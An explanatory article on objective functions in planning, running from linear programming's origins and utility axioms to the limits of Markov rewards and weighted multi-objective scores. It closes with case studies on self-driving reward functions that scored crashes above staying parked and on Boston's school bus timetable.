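# Objective functions: how planning systems define "best", and why the definition is hard to get right

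## How a planner uses an objective function

An objective function assigns a number to each available option so that a person or machine can rank the options and choose the top one. The term comes from mathematical optimisation. Other fields use other names for much the same thing. Machine-learning engineers minimise a loss, economists maximise utility, and programmers who use simulated evolution to produce designs measure fitness. A route finder that looks for the shortest drive has an objective function, as does a chess program that counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

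A planner generates alternatives, predicts what each one leads to, scores the predictions with an objective function and picks one. An alternative can be a single action, a whole plan, a design, or a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation that may come up. The score is the planner's only standard for what is best, so a mistake in the function directly affects the choice.

### The parts of a planner

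Suppose a delivery firm uses a program to plan a van's route from its depot to a customer. The program starts with a set of alternatives: a river road, a main road and a back road. It can't propose sending the goods by train if rail isn't in the set. The program then applies constraints, which are conditions an alternative must meet regardless of its score. The van is too tall for a bridge on the river road, so the program rules out that road even if it is the fastest.

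The program then needs a model to predict what follows from each choice. Here, the model predicts that the main road takes 40 minutes and the back road takes 30, except on one day in five, when a level crossing closes and the trip takes 90. The objective function turns these predictions into scores. In this example it scores travel time, and less is better. Finally, the search procedure compares the alternatives and finds the one with the best score.

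Mathematicians write the choice in one line. With X for the set of alternatives that satisfy the constraints, x for any one of them and f for the objective function:

x* = arg max f(x), over all x in X

x* (read "x-star") is the permitted alternative with the largest value of f. "Arg max" returns the road itself, not its score. When less is better, as with minutes or dollars, the planner minimises f, which is equivalent to maximising −f.

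Chance complicates this a little, because the back road has two possible outcomes. The usual answer is to maximise the expected value of f:

x* = arg max Σ P(o | x) · f(o), summing over all outcomes o

For each alternative, the planner multiplies the score of every outcome by the probability of that outcome if the planner takes that alternative, then adds up the products. It chooses the alternative with the largest sum. If the score f is minus the number of minutes the trip takes, the main road scores −40 and the back road scores 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−90) = −42, so the van takes the main road.

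In their lecture slides *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a process in which a person states what they want and an algorithm chooses x. Here x can also be something other than an action, such as the parameters of a statistical model. When engineers fit such a model to data, f is typically its prediction error plus a penalty for complexity.

A planner can quickly compare two roads, but most planning problems have far more options. George Dantzig, the American mathematician best known for linear programming (the optimisation of problems in which the objective and all the constraints are linear), used the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. There are 4,900 ways to pair one man with one job, but the number of complete assignments is 70 factorial, which is greater than 10 to the power of 100. Dantzig (1981) estimated in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*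 that an Earth filled with computers, each checking a billion assignments a second since the big bang, would still not have checked them all. His simplex method of 1947 found the best assignment in about a second on an IBM mainframe, because it uses the linear structure of the problem instead of checking every assignment.

Problems without this structure are harder. Boyd and Vandenberghe say that optimisation problems cannot, in general, be solved, though an approximate solution is often good enough. They note that local search methods can handle problems as large as training a neural network. These methods find a point that scores better than nearby points, but they don't show how far its score falls short of the best possible. A real planner therefore returns the highest-scoring alternative its search reached, which may not be the x* that the formula defines.

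### Goal tests, costs, utilities and rewards

The simplest objective is a goal test, which checks only whether an outcome meets some condition. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Agent Design Space*, gives the example of an agent whose goal is that Sam has coffee at the end. A goal test is an objective function with two values, 1 if the goal is reached and 0 if it is not, so its expected value is the probability of success. Replacing a graded score with a goal test can change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose the dispatcher asks for delivery within 35 minutes. The van can meet that deadline four days in five on the back road but never on the main road, so it now takes the back road, although the roads and the predictions have not changed.

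A cost is graded: 31 minutes is a little worse than 30, and 90 is a great deal worse. But minutes may still be the wrong unit. If the van carries ice cream that melts after an hour, a 90-minute trip is more than three times as bad as a 30-minute one. A utility function is an objective function whose expected value ranks risky alternatives correctly for the person who holds it, and here it would have to include the loss of the load. Deduct a further 100 points from any trip longer than an hour and the back road falls from −42 to −62, which no longer looks like a close call. (Preferences must satisfy certain conditions of consistency before any such number exists.)

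A reward function gives a score at each step, and the planner maximises the total. Programmers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, where a system acts over a long period and learns from the results as it goes. The van might lose one point for every minute on the road and gain 60 on delivery, so a 40-minute trip would score 20. Because only the total counts, the planner will choose low scores early on if higher scores later more than make up for them.

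For the agent with the coffee, a single condition settles whether the outcome is good, but the textbook doctor has to weigh suffering, life expectancy, quality of life and money. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call the criteria that determine how successful an agent is a "performance measure". They point out that no one fixed measure suits all agents, so somebody has to supply one for each agent.

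### Where the stated objective comes from

A planner's stated objective is the objective function it actually has. This may not match the intended objective, which is the ranking of outcomes that its author would endorse on seeing them.

The oldest way to state an objective is to write it in code. The programmer names the quantities that matter and gives each a coefficient, and the computer adds up the weighted quantities. Anyone can read such a function and check what it counts, but it counts only what the programmer thought to include and could measure.

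Some qualities are hard to define this way, such as whether a summary is clear or a robot's movement looks natural. For these, developers often ask people to rate examples or say which of two they prefer. A learning algorithm then fits a function that reproduces their answers and extends them to cases nobody has rated. The learned function becomes the evaluator, the part of the system that assigns the score. Its score for a new case predicts what the raters would have said, and that prediction can be wrong.

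An instruction in words is a third source, and the usual one for agents built on language models. "Find me the cheapest flight that lands before noon" gives an objective (low price) and a constraint (landing before noon), but no formula. The agent has to work out how to rank the flights from the sentence and from what it has learned about what people usually mean by such requests. If a person or another model grades the result, the grader also has to interpret the sentence, and may read it differently from the agent.

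### The cheapest diet from three foods

The NEOS Guide, an online guide to optimisation, gives the example of planning a diet of corn, milk and wheat bread. The objective is to minimise the cost of the food. The constraints are that the diet must provide between 2,000 and 2,250 calories and between 5,000 and 50,000 units of vitamin A a day.

| Food | Cost per serving | Vitamin A | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
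| Corn | $0.18 | 107 | 72 |
| Milk (2%) | $0.23 | 500 | 121 |
| Wheat bread | $0.05 | 0 | 65 |

With c, m and b for the daily servings of corn, milk and bread, and a limit of ten servings of each, the problem reads:

minimise 0.18c + 0.23m + 0.05b

subject to 2,000 ≤ 72c + 121m + 65b ≤ 2,250

5,000 ≤ 107c + 500m ≤ 50,000

0 ≤ c, m, b ≤ 10

The alternatives are all possible combinations of servings, including fractional ones. The nutrient table is the model, since it predicts which nutrients a given basket will supply. The objective function, on the first line, measures only cost. Without the constraints, the best option would be to buy no food, at a cost of zero.

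With only three foods, the problem can be solved by hand. Bread is by far the cheapest source of energy, at about 8 cents per 100 calories against 19 for milk and 25 for corn, so the eater takes the maximum ten servings, which provide 650 calories for 50 cents. Bread has no vitamin A, and milk supplies it much more cheaply than corn. Ten servings of milk provide exactly the required 5,000 units, along with 1,210 calories, for $2.30. Together, the bread and milk provide 1,860 calories, 140 short of the minimum. Both foods are at their limits, so the rest must come from corn, the most expensive food per calorie: 140 ÷ 72 = 1.94 servings, or 35 cents. The day's food costs $3.15, which matches the NEOS Guide's answer.

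Changing the limits changes the menu. The NEOS Guide reports the result for eleven servings of milk and bread, and the last two rows are calculated the same way.

| Limits in force | Corn | Milk | Bread | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten servings of each food | 1.94 | 10 | 10 | $3.15 |
| Eleven servings of milk and of bread | 0 | 10.62 | 11 | $2.99 |
| No limit on servings | 0 | 10 | 12.15 | $2.91 |
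| No limit on servings, no vitamin A minimum | 0 | 0 | 30.77 | $1.54 |

The NEOS Guide describes limits on servings as a way to improve the quality of the menu, and warns that a diet can meet every nutritional requirement with no regard for taste or variety. The limit of ten therefore adds a preference about eating that is in neither the calorie and vitamin requirements nor the cost function. Without the limit, the solution contains no corn, because nothing in the objective favours corn.

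This wish also has a price, which the eater never stated. It comes to 24 cents a day, the difference between $3.15 and $2.91, in return for not quite two servings of corn. Someone who cares about variety, but not 24 cents' worth, has set the limit too low, and will not learn this from the menu alone. The eater could put the wish into the objective instead, as a surcharge on every serving of a food beyond the tenth. A surcharge of 5 cents would leave the unlimited menu as it was. It has to rise above about 11 cents before corn becomes the better buy, and 11 cents is also, on the NEOS Guide's figures, what the eater would save for each extra serving of bread the limit allowed. A constraint, then, behaves like a term in the objective with a price high enough that no saving elsewhere can outweigh it. (Upper limits on single quantities entered linear programming, according to Dantzig (1990), in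 *The Diet Problem*, after he let a computer plan his own meals.)

The full-sized version of the problem had 77 foods. The economist George Stigler, working by hand with a clever rule of thumb, had found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In the autumn of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators applied the simplex method to his data and, after about 120 man-days of work, found a diet that cost $39.69. They used the same objective as Stigler, so the 24-cent saving came entirely from a better search.

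### Why planners came to need one

Dantzig worked for the US Air Force, which called its schedules of training, supply and deployment "programs". The name linear programming comes from this usage. During the war, many staff agencies worked on each program in a fixed order, each passing its figures to the next. Dantzig (1957) recalled in *Concepts, Origins, and Use of Linear Programming* that the process took about seven months, even with careful scheduling.

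In 1946 George Dantzig was about to leave for a better-paid academic post, and his Pentagon colleagues tried to keep him by challenging him to mechanise the planning. He started from Wassily Leontief's input-output model, a table of what each industry takes from the others and delivers to them. Leontief's table had one process for each product, but the Air Force needed a model with alternative ways of doing the same thing. With alternatives, many different plans can satisfy every equation, so planners also need a rule for choosing one.

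Dantzig's planning model had no objective function at first. People in authority instead arrived at a plan by issuing ad hoc edicts, which Dantzig called ground rules, to narrow the options. In the *Dantzig interview* on PHPSimplex, a website about the simplex method, he describes struggling for a while to add such rules to his model before giving up and adding an objective function to maximise. In his 1990 account, the function's purpose was to drive the system towards an optimum.

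Dantzig complained that the ground rules were at best a means to the objective, and that planners came to mistake them for the objective itself. He wrote in 1981 that a commander who is asked for the goal will say it is to win the war. When pressed about how to win, a Navy man will say by building battleships, while an Air Force general will say by building bombers. Each answer then leads to further rules about how to build them. In *Linear Programming* (2002), Dantzig gives the inability to compute as the chief reason for the lack of interest in optimisation before 1947, because planners who could not compare the alternatives had no use for an exact statement of what they wanted from them.

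These are an inventor's recollections, and the 1981 and 2002 versions share whole passages, so they count as one source. The 1957 paper, written much closer to the events, shows that the ground rules were not abandoned at once. By the spring of 1948 Dantzig's group had recognised that no computer in prospect could optimise a detailed Air Force program, so it proposed simpler "triangular" models that followed the old step-by-step staff procedure. Nine years later the Air Staff was still using those models for detailed work and kept general linear programming for certain areas.

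The idea of an objective function predates 1947. *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024), a memoir by a former student, calls it a mistake to credit Dantzig with the concept; the advance was bringing it into military planning. Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, had formulated problems of exactly this form for Soviet factories in 1939. One example in Kantorovich's *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, which reached English readers only in 1960, concerns a workshop that makes an item out of two different parts, using three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. If every machine splits its day to make equal numbers of both parts, the shop finishes 77 items. If the turret lathes make only the first part, the automatic lathe makes only the second, and the milling machines make whatever is needed to even out the totals, the shop finishes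 86 items with the same equipment.

Kantorovich maximised the number of complete items, not the number of parts. In his example, every machine makes more of the second part than of the first in a day, so a shop that maximised parts would make 230 of the second, none of the first, and no finished items. For a factory with two products and no prescribed mix, he maximised their total value, az + by, where z and y are the quantities of the two products and a and b are their prices per unit in roubles.

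## What a single score can and cannot express

The van's planner started with minutes and the diet problem with dollars, but many preferences don't come with a number. A dispatcher may know only that a 30-minute delivery is better than a 40-minute one and that both are better than a 90-minute one, yet the planner needs a score to maximise. A score can represent preferences only if they are consistent in certain ways, and the requirements are stricter when outcomes are uncertain or spread over time.

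### Rankings without risk

Suppose a person can compare any two of a finite set of alternatives, and the comparisons never run in a circle. A score is then easy to construct by giving each alternative one point for every alternative it beats. The favourite gets the most points and tied alternatives get equal points, so a planner that maximises the score picks what the person would have picked.

When alternatives vary continuously, a ranking needs one more condition to guarantee a score. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that such a ranking has a score if it is also continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change to an alternative cannot move it above others that were clearly better. A ranking that puts safety strictly first, and uses cost only to break ties, fails this condition, and no score can represent it. At each level of safety, a cheap alternative must score higher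 than an expensive one, so each level takes up an interval of the number line, and no two intervals can overlap. Each interval contains a fraction that is in none of the others, so there cannot be more levels than fractions. But there are only as many fractions as whole numbers, and a continuous scale of safety has more levels than that. In practice, people measure safety to a few decimal places and costs have some upper limit, so a score with a large enough weight on safety reproduces the ranking.

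When outcomes are certain, only the order of the scores matters. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for journeys of 30, 40 and 90 minutes lead to the same choices as −30, −40 and −90, or as 1,000, 2 and 1. Economists call such a score an ordinal utility.

When there is risk, however, two sets of scores can rank the journeys identically and still lead the van to take different roads. Scored by minutes, the back road, which is slow one day in five, averages −42, so the van takes the main road, which scores −40. If the scores are instead 3 for the back road on a fast day, 2 for the main road and 1 for the back road on a slow day, the back road averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and the van takes it because 2.6 is higher than the main road's 2.

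The sizes of the gaps therefore need a source, usually a person's choices between gambles. If a 30-minute journey has a utility of 1 and a 90-minute journey has a utility of 0, we can find the utility of 40 minutes by offering the dispatcher a choice between a certain 40 minutes and a gamble that takes 30 minutes with probability p and 90 otherwise. We adjust p until the dispatcher doesn't mind which, and that value of p is the utility of 40 minutes. The back road is this gamble with p at 0.8, so a dispatcher whose break-even point is above 0.8 should take the main road. Counting plain minutes gives a break-even point of 50/60, or about 0.83, which is why the two roads had such similar scores.

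### Four axioms for choices under risk

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved when this procedure works. Their theorem places four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences among lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. All four axioms have critics, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) cites several of these critics alongside the axioms.

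Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang has questioned whether people can always compare virtues such as justice and mercy. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds a small bonus, while someone who can't compare a career in music with one in law may still be stuck if one of them adds the same bonus. A planner has to do something, so it will end up acting on some ranking. This is the usual defense of completeness, but it doesn't show that the person had a ranking. The game theorist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. A planner could similarly keep several utility functions and treat one alternative as better only when all of them agree, though it would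 need another rule for the pairs on which they differ.

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Sensible-looking rules can break it. Suppose a firm compares three hauliers on price, speed and care, and prefers whichever of two is better on more counts. Haulier A ranks first on price, second on speed and third on care. B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Defenders of transitivity point out that a trader could charge this firm a small fee for each swap until it had paid three fees and was back with the haulier it started with. A firm that sees this coming can refuse to trade, so the argument is not decisive. The more basic problem is that a cycle has no best member for a planner to find. To choose one, the firm has to consider how much better each haulier is on each count,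 which its rule ignored.

Continuity requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People accept some gambles even when C is terrible, which is where this requirement looks wrong. If A is a gain of one dollar, B is no change and C is death, many would say that they would never risk their lives for a dollar, but people do cross a road to save one. Governments also put figures on such trades. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020, according to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021). At that rate, a dollar is worth a risk of death of about one in 11.6 million. Someone who still refuses any such trade can drop continuity, as the mathematician Melvin Hausner did in 1953. In his theory, the utility of an outcome is a list of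 numbers in order of priority. The lower-priority numbers then almost never matter, because nearly every real decision slightly changes some serious risk.

Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. In Bowling and colleagues' example, anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.

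The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people break this rule. The first is between a certain $1 million and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies the reverse. One defence of the rule is that leaving with nothing hurts more after turning down a certain million than after losing a long shot. If that disappointment counts as part of the outcome, the choices no longer break the rule. But this defence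 also weakens the rule, because almost any pattern of choices can be made to look consistent if the outcomes can be redescribed freely.

Engineers routinely set limits on averages, and these break independence too. Suppose the delivery firm wants as much profit as possible, provided that its vans are at most 10 minutes late on average. Plan A earns $50 a day with 10 minutes' lateness and plan B earns $80 with 16, so the firm must choose A. Now suppose that whichever plan it chooses runs on only half of the days, picked at random, and that a third plan, which earns $40 a day and is never late, runs on the other half. The mixture with A averages $45 a day and 5 minutes' lateness, and the mixture with B averages $60 and 8 minutes. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the mixture with B. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form and conclude that such constrained problems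 do not always fit their account of a goal. One could equally conclude that the account is too narrow, since a firm with a contract that penalises average lateness has a clear aim and good reason to switch plans.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

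The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many ways in which people's choices depart from them. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is separate from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so the goal may be consistent even when the behaviour isn't. This is a fair defence of the axioms as a standard for stating goals, but it is little help to a developer who has to work out the goal from the behaviour. Preferences can also satisfy every axiom and still be bad, such as those of a person who wants as many road accidents as possible. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utility with another's, which matters when a planner adds them together.

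### Scores summed over time

A utility function can score a whole history at once, while a reward function has to build the score up step by step. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward.

In one sense the four axioms already guarantee this. Take any utility function over histories and let the reward for each step be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened. For the van with the ice cream, which loses 100 points if the trip lasts more than an hour, the reward function would have to subtract 101 points for the sixty-first minute and 1 point for each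 of the others, so the reward would depend on how long the van had been out. Programmers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy a fifth axiom as well. Let t be one step and let h be a history that may follow it. The axiom requires that putting t in front of any two histories multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. Utility then has the form

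u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. The factor is a discount, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. When it equals 1, the axiom has a simple reading. Suppose that two histories are equally likely and that an extra step must come before one of them. Then the person must not care which of the two it delays.

The ice cream van fails this test when the extra step is a ten-minute wait. Trips of 30 and 55 minutes score −30 and −55. With the wait added, they last 40 and 65 minutes and score −40 and −165, so the gap grows from 25 points to 125, a factor of 5. For trips of 30 and 40 minutes, the gap is 10 points both with and without the wait, a factor of 1, so no single factor covers both cases. Adding a clock to the van's observations fixes this, because the wait and the late minutes then look different at different times.

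On this account, the hypothesis holds only for preferences that meet the five axioms, given what the observations record. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who encodes a goal as a reward has already ruled out goals with parts that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

Some tasks that are easy to describe in words cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of moving across a grid in the same direction throughout, where any direction will do. Its smallest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state.

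Suppose a machine moves back and forth between two rooms, pressing a left or right button in each, and its task is to switch buttons every time. Rewards that depend only on the room and the button can't express this task. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second. Pressing left then right must beat pressing left twice, so a + d > a + c, which means d > c. Pressing right then left must beat pressing right twice, so b + c > b + d, which means c > d. These requirements contradict each other, and discounting the second room doesn't help because it shrinks c and d by the same factor. If the state includes the last button pressed, the task becomes trivial to express with a reward of one point for each change of button.

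Abel and colleagues also provide a test that takes a finite environment and a set of acceptable behaviours, writes the requirements as a linear program, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on 200 random tasks per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share without one rose as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Random tasks are not the ones people care about, so the exact shares mean little, but the failures are evidently not confined to contrived puzzles. They also found tasks that have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know in advance where the system will run.

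### Attitudes to risk and ranking every policy

How serious these limits are depends on what counts as expressing a task. If it is enough to make one chosen policy optimal, reward functions can express nearly any task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a reward function can make any policy optimal as long as the policy always takes the same action in the same state. One way is to give a point for each step that follows the policy. But the designer would then need to know the best policy already, and finding it is the planner's job.

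Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order, including the mediocre ones. They do so because the search rarely finds the best policy in a hard problem such as controlling a robot, so the reward has to correctly rank the policies that the search does find.

By this standard, they prove that the only way to merge several rewards into one is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add them up. This excludes maximising the lowest total, putting one aim strictly ahead of another, and maximising one aim once another has reached a threshold, except in degenerate cases where the rule reduces to a single reward anyway. The first rule, for example, requires an agent that can collect a unit of either of two goods at each step to choose whichever it has less of. But a reward that depends only on the current state cannot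 take account of those amounts unless the state records them.

Risk aversion is hard to express for the same reason. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 points on average, but many people would still take the 5. A utility function can express this preference. If utility is the square root of the points, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average. A step-by-step reward can't reproduce a square root, because the first 5 points would have to add 2.24 to the total and the next 5 only 0.93, even though the state and action might be the same both times. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all conceivable histories the same way, their totals differ only in zero point and unit. This rules out the standard formulas economists use for risk aversion.

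The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which covers ordinary practice, and it considers every conceivable sequence of states. The result can fail when the possible sequences are more restricted. For example, if no state recurs and each can be reached by only one path, the current state determines the whole history, so a reward can produce any attitude to risk.

In 2021, David Silver and three colleagues, including Sutton, argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that a single reward can represent weighted mixtures of aims as well as a taste for or aversion to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the use of a single number. According to the theorems, a single reward can represent weighted mixtures, but it can represent attitudes to risk only if the state records gains and losses so far.

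In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. Anyone willing to give up more than two points of mean to reduce the variance by one unit prefers the second policy, which the agent can follow only if it remembers the first draw.

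Other tasks depend on what could happen. "Always be able to return to the starting point" does not require the agent to go back, only to keep a way back open. Skalse and Abate prove that each such task has an ordinary reward function in any one known environment, but that no single reward function works in all environments, unless the task makes no real use of what is possible. For a known building, the designer could list every room with a way back. The designer can't make that list for an unknown building, where the instruction would be most useful.

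### Several aims in one score

Most plans serve more than one aim. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, in which each alternative's score on each aim is multiplied by a weight that reflects the aim's importance, and the results are added. Before choosing any weights, a planner can discard every alternative that is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The remaining alternatives form the Pareto frontier. Choosing among them means accepting less of one aim to get more of another.

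If all the weights are positive, the winner of a weighted sum is always undominated. The reverse does not hold. Take three options that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two aims. None dominates another. Let w be the weight on the first aim and 1 − w the weight on the second:

| Option | Sum at w = 0.3 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.7 | Worse of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
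| (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a planner scores three options on two goals, giving them (10, 0), (0, 10) and a balanced (4, 4), and combines the scores using weights w and 1 − w. The balanced option always gets 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. The other two get 10w and 10(1 − w), which add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. No choice of weights makes the balanced option win. An engineer who adjusts the weights to try to get it will see the planner jump from one extreme to the other as w passes 0.5. The rule "maximise the worse of the two scores" does pick the balanced option.

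On a graph, the balanced option lies below the middle of the straight line joining the two extremes. If it scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. A weighted sum can find only the alternatives on the outer edge of the frontier, so it misses any that lie where the frontier curves inward.

Whether this is a flaw in the weighted sum depends on whether the choice recurs. A planner that alternates between the two extremes averages 5 on each aim, which is better than the balanced option's 4 on both. If the aims are the output of two products over a year, alternating is sensible and rejecting the balanced option is correct. If the scores are what two patients get from a single treatment decision, choosing between the extremes by coin flip also gives each patient an expected 5, but one of them will get nothing.

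The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up different people's utilities. His 1955 theorem, as Skalse and Abate summarise it, rests on three assumptions: each person has a utility function, the group has one too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member expects the same utility from both. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The third assumption is the most open to dispute. Suppose one coin flip gives two people utilities of either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and another gives them either (10, 10) or (0, 0). Each person expects 5 from both flips, so the group has to be indifferent between them. But someone who cares about equality will prefer the second flip, because it always gives both people the same utility.

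A single score can still favour balance. A utility function that gives each outcome the lower of its two scores satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and ranks (4, 4) first, ahead of the coin flip. Using the product of the scores does the same. Averaging each person's score over the lottery first and then taking the lower average violates the independence axiom. Under that rule, each extreme is worth 0 but a coin flip between them is worth 5, so the flip ranks above both of its possible outcomes. People who think a fair chance has value in itself will not object to this.

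The planner can also keep the sum but require a minimum score on each aim. A minimum of 3 leaves only the balanced option here. Or it can keep the aims separate and show a person the undominated options. This works well with three options and two aims, but when there are thousands of options, or an agent must act many times a second, somebody has to settle the trade-offs in advance.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accepted

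Self-driving research shows what happens when researchers design reward functions carelessly. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers to reconstruct each reward function, because only one of the ten papers had described its problem in full.

The method only requires calculating scores for three imagined trips. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway. In the second it stays parked, and in the third it arrives safely. Nearly anyone would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. The ten papers gave enough detail to score the trips under nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

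According to Knox and colleagues, the reward function published in 2017 with the driving simulator CARLA gave a car one point for each metre of progress and deducted at most 0.00002 of a point for collision damage. A car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route would earn about 500 points for progress, while a parked car would earn none.

For the two reward functions that passed, Knox and colleagues used the continuity axiom to ask how much crashing each would tolerate. At some ratio of safe arrivals to crashes, driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

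arrivals per crash = (parked − crash) / (arrival − parked)

In one illustration, a crash scores −10, parking scores −5 and arriving scores 10. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the ratio of arrivals to crashes is 5/15, or one arrival for every three crashes. If a trip is one kilometre long and crashes happen halfway through on average, the car covers a third of a kilometre in successful trips and half a kilometre in failed ones for each crash. The reward function therefore ranks driving above parking for any car that covers more than about 0.83 kilometres per crash.

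One paper on crossing intersections gave a car 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second, so a car that waited out the 20-second limit lost 1 point. Ignoring the small time penalties on trips that ended in a crossing or a crash, a successful crossing scored 2 points more than waiting, and a crash scored 9 points less. A car that crashed once for every four or five successful crossings would therefore score about as well as one that always waited.

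By Knox and colleagues' figures, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimate a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 does, and still count as acceptable under even the strictest of the nine reward functions. The exact multiple is doubtful, because they calculate a score of −515.71 for a crash under that function, while the formula they list for it gives about −2,342 with the same assumptions about speed. Using the formula, the break-even point is roughly one kilometre per crash, which is still less safe than the drunk driver. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world standards of safety don't apply.

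Penalizing crashes lightly during training can make sense, because a learner that drives badly may score best by never moving if every collision carries a heavy penalty. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also found that all eight research groups that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the weights or the terms until the car behaved acceptably. A weight set this way reflects what helped one learning algorithm in one simulator and is little guide to how many safe trips a crash is worth.

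Some of the terms were also badly formed, so better weights alone would not fix the objective. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway to its destination with one that completes half of its trips and doesn't set out on the rest. A reward proportional to distance gives both the same average score, but a commuter would much prefer the second. They suggest expressing every effect of a trip in money, so that the terms share a unit and need no weights. This makes the trade-offs explicit, but someone still has to set a monetary value on effects such as frightening a passenger.

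The rewards in this study are at least six years old and came from research prototypes, so the figures cannot be applied to the cars that companies operate today. The check takes little effort, and it works for any planner that can choose to do nothing.

### Boston's school timetable

When a city sets a timetable, it trades some people's interests against those of others. A school bus can serve several schools in one morning only if they start at different times, so a district's start times largely determine how many buses it needs. In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a national competition for a better way to plan its bus routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the district wanted greater efficiency, a way to model policy changes, and new school start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology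 won with an algorithm that assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes, and assigns vehicles to the routes.

With only three permitted start times, 100 schools have 3¹⁰⁰ possible timetables, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many for anyone to compare by hand. A search on this scale needs a score that weighs the cost of buses against the hours that suit students of different ages.

The 2017 plan would have given many high schools later start times and many elementary schools earlier ones. Parents objected, and the district shelved the new times. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that parents in other communities facing similar changes worried about after-school activities, transport and meal times. Dimitris Bertsimas, the professor of operations research on the MIT team, explained the opposition by saying, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big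 picture."

That is one reading. Another is that the parents were right to question how the big picture had been added up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new timetable makes 10,000 families better off by 2 points each and 1,000 families worse off by 15. The total rises by 5,000 points, so a planner that maximises the sum adopts it. A planner that looks after the worst-off family would reject it, along with almost any other change to a large district, since some family nearly always loses. Neither rule settles how large a loss the city may impose on a minority for the benefit of the rest. The points are doubtful as well, because nothing in utility theory shows that one family's 2 is on the same scale as another's 15. (Some of what families cared about may not have been in the score at all, which is a separate problem.)

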